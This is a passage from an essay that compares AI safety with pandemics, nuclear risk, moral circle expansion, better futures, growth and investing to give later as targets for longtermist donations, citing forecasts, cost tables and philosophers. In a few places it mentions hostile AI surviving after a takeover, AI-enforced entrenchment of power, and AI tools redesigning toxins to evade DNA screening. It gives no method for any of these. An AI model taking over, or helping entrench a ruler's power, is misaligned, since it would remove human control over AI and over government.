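Specialists and outsiders disagree mainly about the size of the risk. The worried experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', but in the biological study both experts and superforecasters thought safeguards could substantially reduce the danger.

The two issues are hard to separate, though. In their written reasons, some members of the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That belief lowers their estimate of the risk, but it also implies that a donation would achieve less, because society would act anyway. Pessimism can likewise affect both estimates. A participant quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are often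 best placed to benefit from it. A donor who combines the most worried group's estimate of danger with the most hopeful group's estimate of tractability may have two beliefs that hardly anyone holds together.

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI improves. Most participants in the biological study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They may not have underestimated the harm, since solving problems in a test is easier than causing an epidemic. But if progress is again faster than the panel expects, its conditional forecasts imply a higher risk. Faster progress would also leave less time for the security research that O'Brien and colleagues expect to take years.

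## How other long-term causes compare

Many of the doubts about whether money can change the course of AI also apply to the other long-term causes a donor might choose instead. The table compares the main alternatives on what is at stake, how long a success lasts, the evidence that effort works, and how crowded the field is.

| Cause | Stakes | How long a success lasts | Evidence that effort works | Crowding |
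|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention | Millions to billions of lives, possibly extinction | Years for equipment, permanently if it prevents extinction | Trials and laboratory tests | Governments spend billions, little of it on the worst cases |
| Nuclear risk | Up to billions of lives, extinction unlikely | Often 15 to 60 years for a treaty | Case histories with disputed credit | About $45 million a year from donors, far more from governments |
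| Wider moral concern | How the powerful treat weaker minds | Unknown, unless values become fixed | History of reform movements | Almost nobody aims at the far future |
| Better futures if humanity survives | Perhaps most of the future's value | Very long if AI fixes institutions | Almost none | Almost empty |
| Growth and institutions | Living standards and decisions everywhere | Decades, perhaps centuries | Good for some policies, weak for donations | The most crowded |
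| Investing to give later | Whatever cause is best later | Depends on the later grant | Long record of investment returns | Few funds |

### Pandemics

Pandemic prevention has the best evidence, because much of it works by blocking or killing germs, which researchers can measure. During COVID-19, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages in which they gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. They estimated that the program cost $10,000 to $52,000 per life saved, which is 2.5 to 13 times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

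Better equipment for preventing airborne infection exists. A reusable respirator costs roughly $30, and the best filters stop at least 99.97% of fine particles. Far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, can disinfect air while people are in the room. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues ran five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber and cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98.4%. Results outside the laboratory vary more. During a 1941 measles epidemic in Philadelphia, 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without one. Later school trials found much weaker effects, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home.

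Screening synthetic DNA orders could prevent some attacks. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Forecasters judged that screening and protection against jailbreaks would together remove most of the extra epidemic risk from AI.

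The value of such measures depends on whose lives count. Suppose the United States stockpiled a $30 respirator for each of 50 million essential workers, at a cost of $1.5 billion. At $7 million per life, the stockpile would pay for itself if it saved 214 lives in expectation. To save as many lives per dollar as bednets, it would have to save 375,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a pandemic comes before the respirators wear out, they would have to save 3.75 million Americans in that pandemic, over three times as many as COVID-19 killed. But for someone who counts 10¹⁴ future people, the stockpile would match bednets if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 270 million.

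In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to disappear, since a hostile AI would remain after a takeover. A virus could kill every human without harming most other animals, and he finds it plausible that no other species would develop anything like human culture. Another participant considered extinction from a pandemic very unlikely unless AI played a part.

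Governments already fund most pandemic work, though their interest fades between outbreaks. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan, but Congress never provided most of the money. AI makes pandemic work more valuable because it makes biological weapons easier to build, and a hostile AI might use one itself. Respirators filter out a virus regardless of who designed it, so someone who doubts that campaigners can steer AI companies has little reason to doubt that respirators would help. They should be more cautious about campaigns for DNA-screening laws, which also depend on persuasion.

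### Nuclear weapons

Private funding to reduce nuclear risk has a longer history than funding for AI safety. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations made grants for international security in 1984, but only 25 did in 1994. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest that remained, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30 million project. Its board had wanted to halt the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025, but no longer thought this realistic.

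Private funding for nuclear security has fallen less than the number of funders. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur provided some $15 million. Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million, so she expected a gap of only about $5 million a year. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives a current total of about $45 million, a fall of roughly a quarter after inflation. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists annual totals that suggest a much steeper drop, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, but a few multi-year grants can distort the figure for any one year.

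Good nuclear-risk projects seem to lack money. Carnegie Corporation of New York and several other funders set up a $10.2 million consortium in April 2025. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, told Axios (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025) that people might look back on this as the time when the field "was revitalized". The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie reports that 12 projects received $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals had asked for over $68 million, more than 12 times what the consortium awarded.

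How neglected MacArthur's departure leaves the field depends on whether governments do the same work as private donors. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian efforts such as arms control and safeguards. If private money merely adds to that, MacArthur's $15 million was less than 1% of the total, and with logarithmic returns its departure made the next dollar less than 1% more valuable. If donors do work that governments can't, only the private $47 million matters, and losing $15 million of it makes the next dollar almost 50% more valuable. The second view fits unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, which can continue when diplomats have stopped speaking, but it fits research on the size of arsenals less well.

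Longview Philanthropy credits donors with two large successes. They funded the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and helped shape the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the missile-defence treaty of 1972. They also supported the early work on the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons. Longview raises money for nuclear work, so it has an interest in this account. Persbo and Seyle quote a MacArthur vice president as saying that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War. Both claims could be true, because donors may have done little to bring down the Soviet Union but still had a useful plan ready when it fell.

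Some of the treaties have lasted much longer than others. The test ban is still in force, but the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. Dismantling weapons has been a more lasting gain, though a government can build new ones.

If nuclear war is as likely and as deadly as some fear, donors would not need much influence to justify the cost of trying to prevent it. A 40% chance of war this century is about 0.5% a year. If a war would kill 5 billion people, the $45 million donors spend each year would match bednets in cost per life saved by reducing the risk by about one part in 2,300. If a war would kill 50 million, they would have to reduce it by one part in 23, which is far more than their record clearly supports.

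The case for nuclear work as a long-term cause is weaker, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Robichaud argues, in Toma's summary, that frightened governments might then expand surveillance, turn to biological weapons or rely on AI before it was safe. Part of the long-term value of preventing nuclear war therefore depends on how a war would affect the use of AI. Longview already funds research on AI in targeting and command systems. Still, saving people from a nuclear war would be worthwhile even if AI stalled. A sceptic about AI policy should be somewhat less sceptical about nuclear work, because inspectors can count warheads and governments have reduced their arsenals. But the evidence that donations caused those reductions is no better than the evidence for many AI campaigns.

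### Widening moral concern

Some longtermists would rather change what people care about. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, compares AI alignment with efforts to extend moral concern to beings who now get little of it, including farmed animals and, in future, digital minds. He fears that powerful people or machines will use huge numbers of weaker minds as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment without recognising that they suffer.

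Anthis thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero because very good and very bad outcomes roughly cancel out. If so, preventing extinction achieves little, while improving values could turn a terrible future into a good one. Suppose the best future is worth +1, the worst −1 and extinction 0. Preventing extinction can then gain at most 1, while improving values can gain up to 2. Anthis considers this twofold difference too small to settle which should take priority. He also rejects the common argument that humanity should survive to keep its options open, because survival keeps bad options open too and helps only if people will choose well.

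His stronger argument is that this work is neglected. In 2018 he knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that explicitly worked on moral concern for the sake of the far future, the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded. The difference is smaller if farm-animal charities are counted, since a leading group of them had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, compared with about $6.6 million for all AI safety. AI safety funding has since grown many times over, which strengthens his argument. He also expects the neglect to continue, because people have a selfish reason to want AI under control and no such reason to care about digital workers.

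Moral progress can be reversed, though. Anthis considers the objection that an AI that stays aligned would solve the alignment problem permanently, whereas each generation may have to be persuaded again to widen its moral concern, and society might even drift back towards some natural level of concern. He doubts that such a level exists, and thinks there is a significant chance that rapid progress in AI will lock in society's values.

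That reply makes his cause depend heavily on AI. A campaign would have to change the values of whoever controls the decisive systems in time. British campaigners formed their main society against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807 or abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. If AI makes values permanent within 20 years, a similar campaign starting now might be only half finished. Even a campaign that succeeded in time would achieve little unless somebody had also solved alignment.

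Anthis concedes that technical research tends to be easier than social change, and calls this the best argument for working on alignment. Successful campaigns against cages for hens show that small groups can change what companies do, but they don't show that executives care more about hens or would extend the same concern to software. Anyone who doubts that donors can influence AI policy should be at least as doubtful that they can widen moral concern.

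### Better futures if humanity survives

MacAskill (2025) makes a broader version of this argument in *Introducing Better Futures*, which divides long-term work into Surviving (avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment) and Flourishing (improving the future given survival). The supplement to the series, Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival (S) multiplied by the value of the future given survival (F), as a share of the best feasible future's value.

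MacAskill suggests an 80% chance of survival (S) and a surviving future worth 10% of the best (F). Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. In general, the second gain is S(1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S)F) times the first. The first three rows below use his figures, and the last two apply his formula to more optimistic views of the future.

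| Chance of survival | Value of a surviving future | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

The result depends mostly on F, and low values of F depend on a disputed moral view. MacAskill describes a happy, peaceful society that stays in the solar system for five billion years. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, because a civilisation could reach about 10²² stars. MacAskill told the symposium that this conflicts with his common-sense intuitions. If value has an upper limit, he thinks such a society would probably be more than halfway to that limit. Preventing catastrophe looks much better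 on that view, provided survivors would build such a society.

At the symposium, Mogensen objected that while extinction is permanent, people keep changing their values and institutions, so improvements to them seem unlikely to last unless some event locks them in. He asked whether the case for better futures depends on expecting such an event soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend whole star systems against any attacker. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

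MacAskill developed his answer in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which also challenges the idea that extinction is special. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this region of space. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the civilisation that replaced ours would be as good, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it first appears. This discount relies on untestable guesses about evolution and aliens, and it applies only to the far future, so it doesn't reduce the loss to people alive today.

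He also adds detail to his and Greaves's account of AI-enforced rule. A government that has trained an AI to enforce its constitution could periodically restart the original AI to check whether later versions have drifted. Without planning for eternity, the government might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Citizens might not object, because a government that can design new people or digital minds can make them loyal.

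Each step requires a kind of control over AI that developers don't yet have. If alignment stays unreliable, the enforcer may not preserve the constitution. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his 2022 book, suggests that values might also stop changing because competition between many groups favours whichever values spread best. Improving society's values beforehand might then achieve nothing, because more competitive values would replace them anyway.

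MacAskill claims only that Flourishing is about as important as Surviving, and he calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. He argues that the neglect of Flourishing should outweigh its low tractability, since so few people work on it. He also recalls that he was very sceptical about work on AI takeover a decade ago, and donors can now choose from dozens of organisations. Those organisations give donors somewhere to spend money, but their number doesn't show that the danger of takeover has fallen.

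Nearly all of this cause's value depends on AI. MacAskill's suggested work includes preventing a small group from taking power, giving AI systems good values and deciding what rights digital minds should have. A person who thinks no one can influence AI should reject these projects too. But someone who expects companies to solve alignment anyway could still favour them.

### Growth and institutions

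Each cause discussed so far targets a particular danger or decision. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasted such targeted efforts with broad ones, which make people richer, better informed or better governed in the hope that they will handle whatever problems arise. Broad efforts could help against dangers nobody has thought of, so they appeal to people who distrust forecasts.

Some of the evidence is good. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019 that a country that becomes democratic has about 20% higher income per person after 25 years than it otherwise would. In a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues found that a training course of about an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. But these results aren't enough to estimate what a donation would achieve. That would also require knowing how much a donor must spend to make a country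 democratic, or how much better decisions become when officials forecast better.

Reforms can also disappear quickly. In 2018, voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The state legislature banned it in 2025. Close referendum results usually last much longer, but a city's reform survives only while the state permits it.

The larger problem for broad work is that speeding up progress may have a limited effect on a long future. Suppose a project makes humanity richer one year sooner, and this is worth at most one extra year of a good future. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million does as much good. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future is so short that the extra year is worth as much as cutting this century's risk by 0.2 percentage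 points. Broad work therefore compares much better for people who expect the risk of extinction to stay high.

The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, and governments, companies and voters all have reasons to want growth. A donation is tiny by comparison, though promoting a neglected reform may still cost little. Growth also has mixed effects on AI safety, because richer societies can spend more on it but also build more data centres. Growth has visibly improved billions of lives, so doubts about steering AI don't count against every broad effort, but they do weaken the claim that a slightly wiser public will control AI better. That control would depend on the same politicians and companies as a targeted campaign.

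### Investing to give later

A donor who finds none of these convincing can invest the money and wait. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $11,500 in 50 years and $130,000 in 100. Later donors will also know more about which projects work.

Long-lived funds depend on the people who run them. Benjamin Franklin left equal sums to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be invested for two centuries. When the funds ended, Boston's held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Future trustees may also have different aims from the donor's, and a government may tax or seize the money.

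A donor who invests now to give later may also miss the years that matter most. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI settles the important questions within ten years and leaves the donor's money useless. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 grows to $1,629 in ten years, but the expected usable amount is only $814. The return would have to be 7.2% to break even. If other donors increase AI safety spending tenfold in the meantime, and returns to that spending are logarithmic, the $814 is equivalent to only $81 given today. Waiting makes more sense for a donor who expects AI to progress slowly, or who wants to fund a cause that will still need money in 50 years.

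An investor can partly hedge against this. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has shown that a foundation may do more good by owning shares in an industry it wants to counteract, because it then has more money when the industry grows and does more damage. Shares in AI companies would work the same way, but they would be of little use if a catastrophe came before anyone could sell them and spend the proceeds.

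The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge helps to run, invests so that it can act on opportunities such as a major funder leaving an important field. When MacArthur left nuclear security, the fund's committee considered stepping in, but the fund had not yet grown large enough to use the opportunity. Founders Pledge concluded that a grant of $1,500 to $2,000 to an organisation working directly on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic. The fund instead helped to pay for a report in which Toma calls the moment pivotal for nuclear philanthropy and says that commitments made in the next three years would shape the field for decades.

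A sceptic about AI has some reason to wait if the problem is that nobody yet knows what works. They have less reason to wait if they think competition between companies and countries will defeat any effort, because more money and better research later would not remove that obstacle.

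## Whether AI should outrank every other cause

A donor might drop bednets or pandemic work for AI for either of two reasons. AI might undercut the other cause by removing the value of work on it, as it would for a malaria charity if an AI system were about to eradicate malaria. Or AI might outweigh the other cause, in which case work on that cause would still be valuable but AI work would be worth more. If AI undercuts a cause, everyone has a reason to stop working on it, whatever they think of AI safety. Whether AI outweighs a cause depends on how much AI work achieves, which is much harder to estimate.

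### Does AI make other work pointless?

People who think AI weakens the case for working on other causes usually argue that aligned AI will solve the other problems, that misaligned AI will kill everyone anyway, or that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be useless.

The inventions that optimists expect from a superintelligent system, such as better malaria drugs and cheap meat grown without animals, would help nobody until companies produced them, governments allowed them and people accepted them. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but US aid paid for them in many countries, and a better drug would not replace clinics lost to cuts in that aid. Researchers projected in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the cuts could lead to over 14 million extra deaths from all causes by 2030.

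AI may also help the opponents of some causes. This isn't a concern for malaria, but meat companies can use AI to make factory farms cheaper and to lobby against reform. An aligned system would not necessarily object, because most of the people it serves buy meat. Some animal advocates are more hopeful. They think that once AI has designed an efficient way to make meat substitutes, investors could build enough factories within a couple of years. Even then, a campaign that frees hens from their cages next year would spare them some suffering in the meantime.

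The optimistic argument also weakens the case for some work on AI. Automated researchers already beat people at finding fixes for well-measured alignment failures, so a donor who leaves malaria research to future AI systems should be willing to leave them part of alignment research too.

The pessimists' argument that nothing else matters if everyone is about to die is strong only for someone who is nearly certain of disaster and also thinks that AI work could prevent it. If the chance of everyone dying is 10%, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. A nuclear war would also undo most charitable work, but few people think that charities should therefore stop vaccinating children. Some AI disasters would even make other work more valuable. If AI might entrench a dictatorship or greatly expand factory farming, strengthening democracy or concern for animals now could limit the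 damage.

The argument from disruption, that people should save money until the new world is clear, is open to several objections. People have wrongly expected such a complete break before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or one government would rule the world. None of these happened, and ordinary armies and diplomacy still mattered after the invention of the atomic bomb. Some of what people learn now, such as whether chickens feel pain, should also stay useful. An organisation that stops work for ten years loses the people who know how to do it. Disruption also threatens AI work, since a law written for today's systems may become obsolete as fast as a plan for rural clinics.

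AI can also make work on other causes more valuable. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons achieve little while most would-be attackers don't know how to use those ingredients. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the controls do much more good.

### How much value is left

A donor can allow for undercutting without dismissing whole causes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance each year of making a programme irrelevant, either by solving the problem or by causing a catastrophe. A benefit due in year t then keeps 0.9^t of its value. The table shows how much value is left, on average, when benefits are spread evenly over a period.

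| When the benefits arrive | 3% chance per year | 10% chance per year | 25% chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 94% | 81% | 58% |
| Years 4 to 10 | 81% | 49% | 16% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 63% | 20% | 2% |

If there is a 10% chance each year that AI will either cause a catastrophe or eradicate malaria, bednets keep 81% of their expected value, because they wear out after about three years. The cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to about $4,900. A child saved by a net should then live for decades, and would lose those years only in a catastrophe, not if AI eradicated malaria. With the same yearly chance of AI ending its benefits, a campaign that pays off in years 11 to 20 loses four-fifths of its value.

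Some people propose a simpler rule, which is to cut the expected value of every other cause by 50% to 90%. This can undervalue work that also influences AI. For a slow campaign, there is on average an 80% chance that AI transforms the world before the benefits arrive. If the campaign did no good in those cases, it would keep 20% of its original value. But suppose the campaign is for an animal welfare law, and that in a tenth of those cases the law influences how AI systems treat animals and so does ten times as much good. That adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or 80% of the original value, which restores the campaign's full value. The tenth and the tenfold increase are invented, but no single discount can suit both this campaign and one that wouldn't influence AI.

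### Outweighed without being undercut

Many people who put AI first accept all this but reply that AI is so important that other work can keep nearly all its value and still be the worse choice. If spending $1 billion on AI work averts 1% of catastrophes, it saves a life for $63 on the most worried forecasters' estimate of the risk. Bednets, at $4,900 per life saved, then cost 78 times as much, even though AI has hardly reduced their value. On the sceptical forecasters' estimate, bednets do about twice as much good per dollar as AI work.

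Critics of the undercutting argument reply that they did not set out to settle which causes AI outweighs, since that would take a far larger comparison. They doubt that AI outweighs every other cause, and suspect that some projects on climate change or factory farming are very large and hard for AI to replace. They want funders to judge individual projects, including AI projects, on their merits.

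That is good advice, but it leaves the donor's choice open. It can also encourage people to ask only whether their current work is still useful. Someone who has spent ten years on rural health will usually find that it is, and may never ask whether they could do more good elsewhere. The best causes are probably different for someone who expects transformative AI in five years than for someone who expects it in fifty.

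### When to put everything into one cause

Suppose a donor thinks doubling spending on AI would do nine times as much good as doubling spending on another cause. If both have logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 9 ÷ a for AI and 1 ÷ b for the other cause, where a and b are the amounts already spent on each. As long as 9 ÷ a is larger, moving a dollar to AI does more good. The two are equal when a is nine times b, so the best split gives AI 90% of the money. If the donor thought the ratio was 99 to 1 instead, AI would get 99%.

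The more slowly returns diminish, the more funding should be concentrated on one cause. Under the square-root pattern found in young scientific fields, the same 9-to-1 judgement implies giving AI 81 times as much as the other cause, or nearly 99% of the total. Every dollar should go to AI only if returns do not diminish at all.

The split applies to everyone's money combined, so a small donor should rarely divide her own. If funders spend $10 billion on the two causes and $6 billion of it goes to AI, AI is $3 billion short of its 90% share, and a donor with $1 million should give it all to AI. If AI already received $9.5 billion, she should give the whole million to the other cause, even though she still considers AI nine times as important.

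Foundations can make a mistake by setting budgets for broad groups of causes. If a foundation has a fixed budget for existential risks and spends more of it on AI, it has to cut nuclear and pandemic work, even though AI may be making both dangers worse. It might be wiser to take some of the money from programmes that produce results only after twenty years.

Defenders of a mixed portfolio often call it a hedge against being wrong about when AI will arrive or whether anyone can steer it. Hedging makes sense for an investor, because losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help. It makes less sense for a donor who wants to do as much good as possible in expectation, because her estimates already include the chance that AI arrives late. Better reasons to spread the money are diminishing returns and the difficulty of rebuilding a field after its experts have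 left, which could be a serious problem if AI turned out to be slower or safer than expected.

### How far longtermism goes

The same issue arises for longtermism in general. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form from an expansive one. On the minimal form, philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to risks from technology. On the expansive form, there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, the far future determines which option is better in nearly every decision, and both claims would stay true for decades even if the world devoted over half its income to improving the far future. They think the expansive form may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative.

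Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world can spend money only on present consumption and on reducing existential risk, with logarithmic returns to both. The world now spends 0.001% of its income, or about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. The best share depends heavily on how many times more good the next dollar does there than in the hands of someone who lives on $500 a year. They calculate the best share for ratios of 10 and 10,000, and the other rows of the table apply their method.

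| Value of the next dollar spent on existential risk, relative to cash for the very poor | Best share of world income |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 4,000 times | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

Greaves and MacAskill's figures give AI work a 4,000-fold advantage over bednets if there will be 10¹⁴ future people. Under these assumptions, their argument for spending the next $100 on AI work would also support spending half of the world's income on it. Even a tenfold advantage would justify 250 times the present spending, though almost all of the world's income would still go to other things. A reader who finds it absurd to spend half of all income this way can doubt the 4,000-fold figure, or doubt that returns stay logarithmic over such a range. She can also accept that the spending would be best but deny that people have a duty to make such a sacrifice.

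Greaves and Tarsney describe two worlds that might follow from very large spending on reducing risk. In the first, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, farms grow just enough rice and beans to feed them, and there is little health care or art. In the second, specialised safety work soon runs out of good projects, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are sound government, education and prosperity. They find the first somewhat less plausible, partly because people would burn out or rebel long before reaching it. If they are right, a world that took AI risk extremely seriously would still spend most of its money on things people already want.

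They are also unsure how many kinds of project can help the far future. Apart from work on risks from technology, they consider investing to give later and settling space the most promising. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so settling space sooner could permanently enlarge what humanity can use. They think the case for trying to permanently change values or institutions depends much more on subjective guesses.

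Most decisions do not offer a choice between AI safety and something else. A transport minister, for example, cannot legally give the bus budget to AI researchers. But almost any choice could affect the far future. If someone donates half of the money she has left each month to preventing engineered pandemics, buying an expensive breakfast slightly reduces her donation. If the future is worth astronomically more than the present, even that tiny effect could matter more than her enjoyment of the breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney find this reasoning suggestive but inconclusive, because such indirect effects may be too weak to matter unless the stakes are astronomical.

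### Moral uncertainty and personal fit

A donor may also be unsure which moral view is right. If she multiplies each option's value on each view by her confidence in that view and adds up the results, the views that assign the largest values tend to determine her choice. Preventing extinction is 12,500 times as valuable if she counts 10¹⁴ future people instead of the 8 billion alive. Even 1% confidence in the larger count makes AI work about 126 times as valuable as it would be on the smaller count alone. Critics of this method doubt that values on different moral views share a common scale.

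She could instead split her budget among the views in proportion to her confidence in each, and spend each share on whatever is best according to that view. Suppose she has 40% confidence in a view that counts future people, 40% in one that counts only living humans, and 20% in one that puts animals first. The first 40% would go to AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, the second 40% would also go to AI if the risk of extinction were above roughly 0.3%, and to bednets if it were below. AI would therefore get either 80% or 40% of her budget, and the animal share might still go to cage-free campaigns.

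When a person chooses a job, her abilities matter more than her moral views. If an AI role is nine times as important as another role but she would be a tenth as effective in it, the other role is slightly better. People who urge a move into AI reply that such a poor fit is rarer than it seems because the field also needs managers, writers, psychologists and people with political experience. For students, the choice also depends on when transformative AI arrives. A student who drops a long degree to start at once does well if it arrives in five years, but if it takes thirty, she may have given up the expertise that would have made her most useful.

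### What organisations have decided

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research many others until 2025. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explained that AGI by 2030 now looked plausible and that the next few years offered a chance to influence it before laws and norms were fixed. The organization kept its older material online but raised its bar for listing jobs unrelated to AI and for publishing anything new on other subjects.

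Work that isn't about AI, such as protection against pandemics, can still qualify after the change, because 80,000 Hours judges work by how much it helps AI go well. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not succeed and that other causes would become more neglected. It suggested that somebody else could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. This is consistent with the reasoning about shared budgets, since one organisation can specialise completely without wanting everyone to do the same.

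Critics of the shift worry that a movement that stops comparing causes will not notice if AI is no longer the best one. They also fear that organisations will grow so used to seeking influence over AI policy that they forget why they wanted it. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that some signs were concerning and said she would "love to see more cause prioritisation research". She added that it is hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing one plan with enough focus to succeed.

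In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruists widen their work on the AI transition beyond safety. He had complained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that companies were trying to build AGI without any vision of how humans and trillions of AI systems should live together. He did not claim to have one either: "I have no clue what that good society looks like." Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his articles, which give an idea of what the wider agenda includes. In 2026 he wrote about the character AI systems should have, when they should act for the good of others unprompted, and practical projects to prepare for AGI.

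A wider agenda makes it easier to say that AI should dominate, because more work counts as AI work. In the example of the divided budget, the money allocated to the animal view could fund efforts to influence how AI systems treat animals, and AI's share could reach 100% without any change in the donor's values. Someone who wants "nearly everything" to go to AI in this broad sense may disagree very little with someone who supports a mix of causes, though they would still disagree about whether to fund bednets.

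### If AI matters less than expected

AI would deserve a smaller share of these budgets if it mattered less than its supporters expect. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against one reason for their expectations, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 forecast, extrapolated from past growth, that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the UN projection he cites has the population levelling off at about 11 billion.

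He also gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, as they did in medicine, where each billion dollars of research produced over 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the process becomes only ten times faster. Chips need energy, factories and materials, and their parts cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

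The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds. Whether growth counts as linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. The danger depends on what AI systems can do, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

Events up to late 2026 support part of Thorstad's case and count against another part. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that developers might soon be able to build a system that could create its own successor. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has become 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of help from AI, which suggests that the feedback Thorstad doubts has begun. But we would also expect a single doubling of speed if bottlenecks limited the gain. A singularity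 would require the speed to keep rising through many rounds of improvement, and a year of data cannot show that.

Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, AI could still be very dangerous. A dictator could use systems no more intelligent than people to run a police state, and AI could help terrorists make a virus. The AI takeover that Greaves and MacAskill describe depends much more on runaway growth than these dangers do. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad argues for a focus on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. Work on authoritarianism overlaps with work on AI-enabled dictatorship, so his priorities may be closer to MacAskill's wider agenda than to bednets alone.

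Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the speed of AI's effects more than its potential. They group AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They call it a "normal technology" but write that this "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that several steps separate a model from its effects. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products companies build on it and from the slow process of people learning to use them. O'Reilly gives an example of slow adoption. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used its more capable reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect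 that self-improving AI, if it arrived, would spread slowly for the same reasons.

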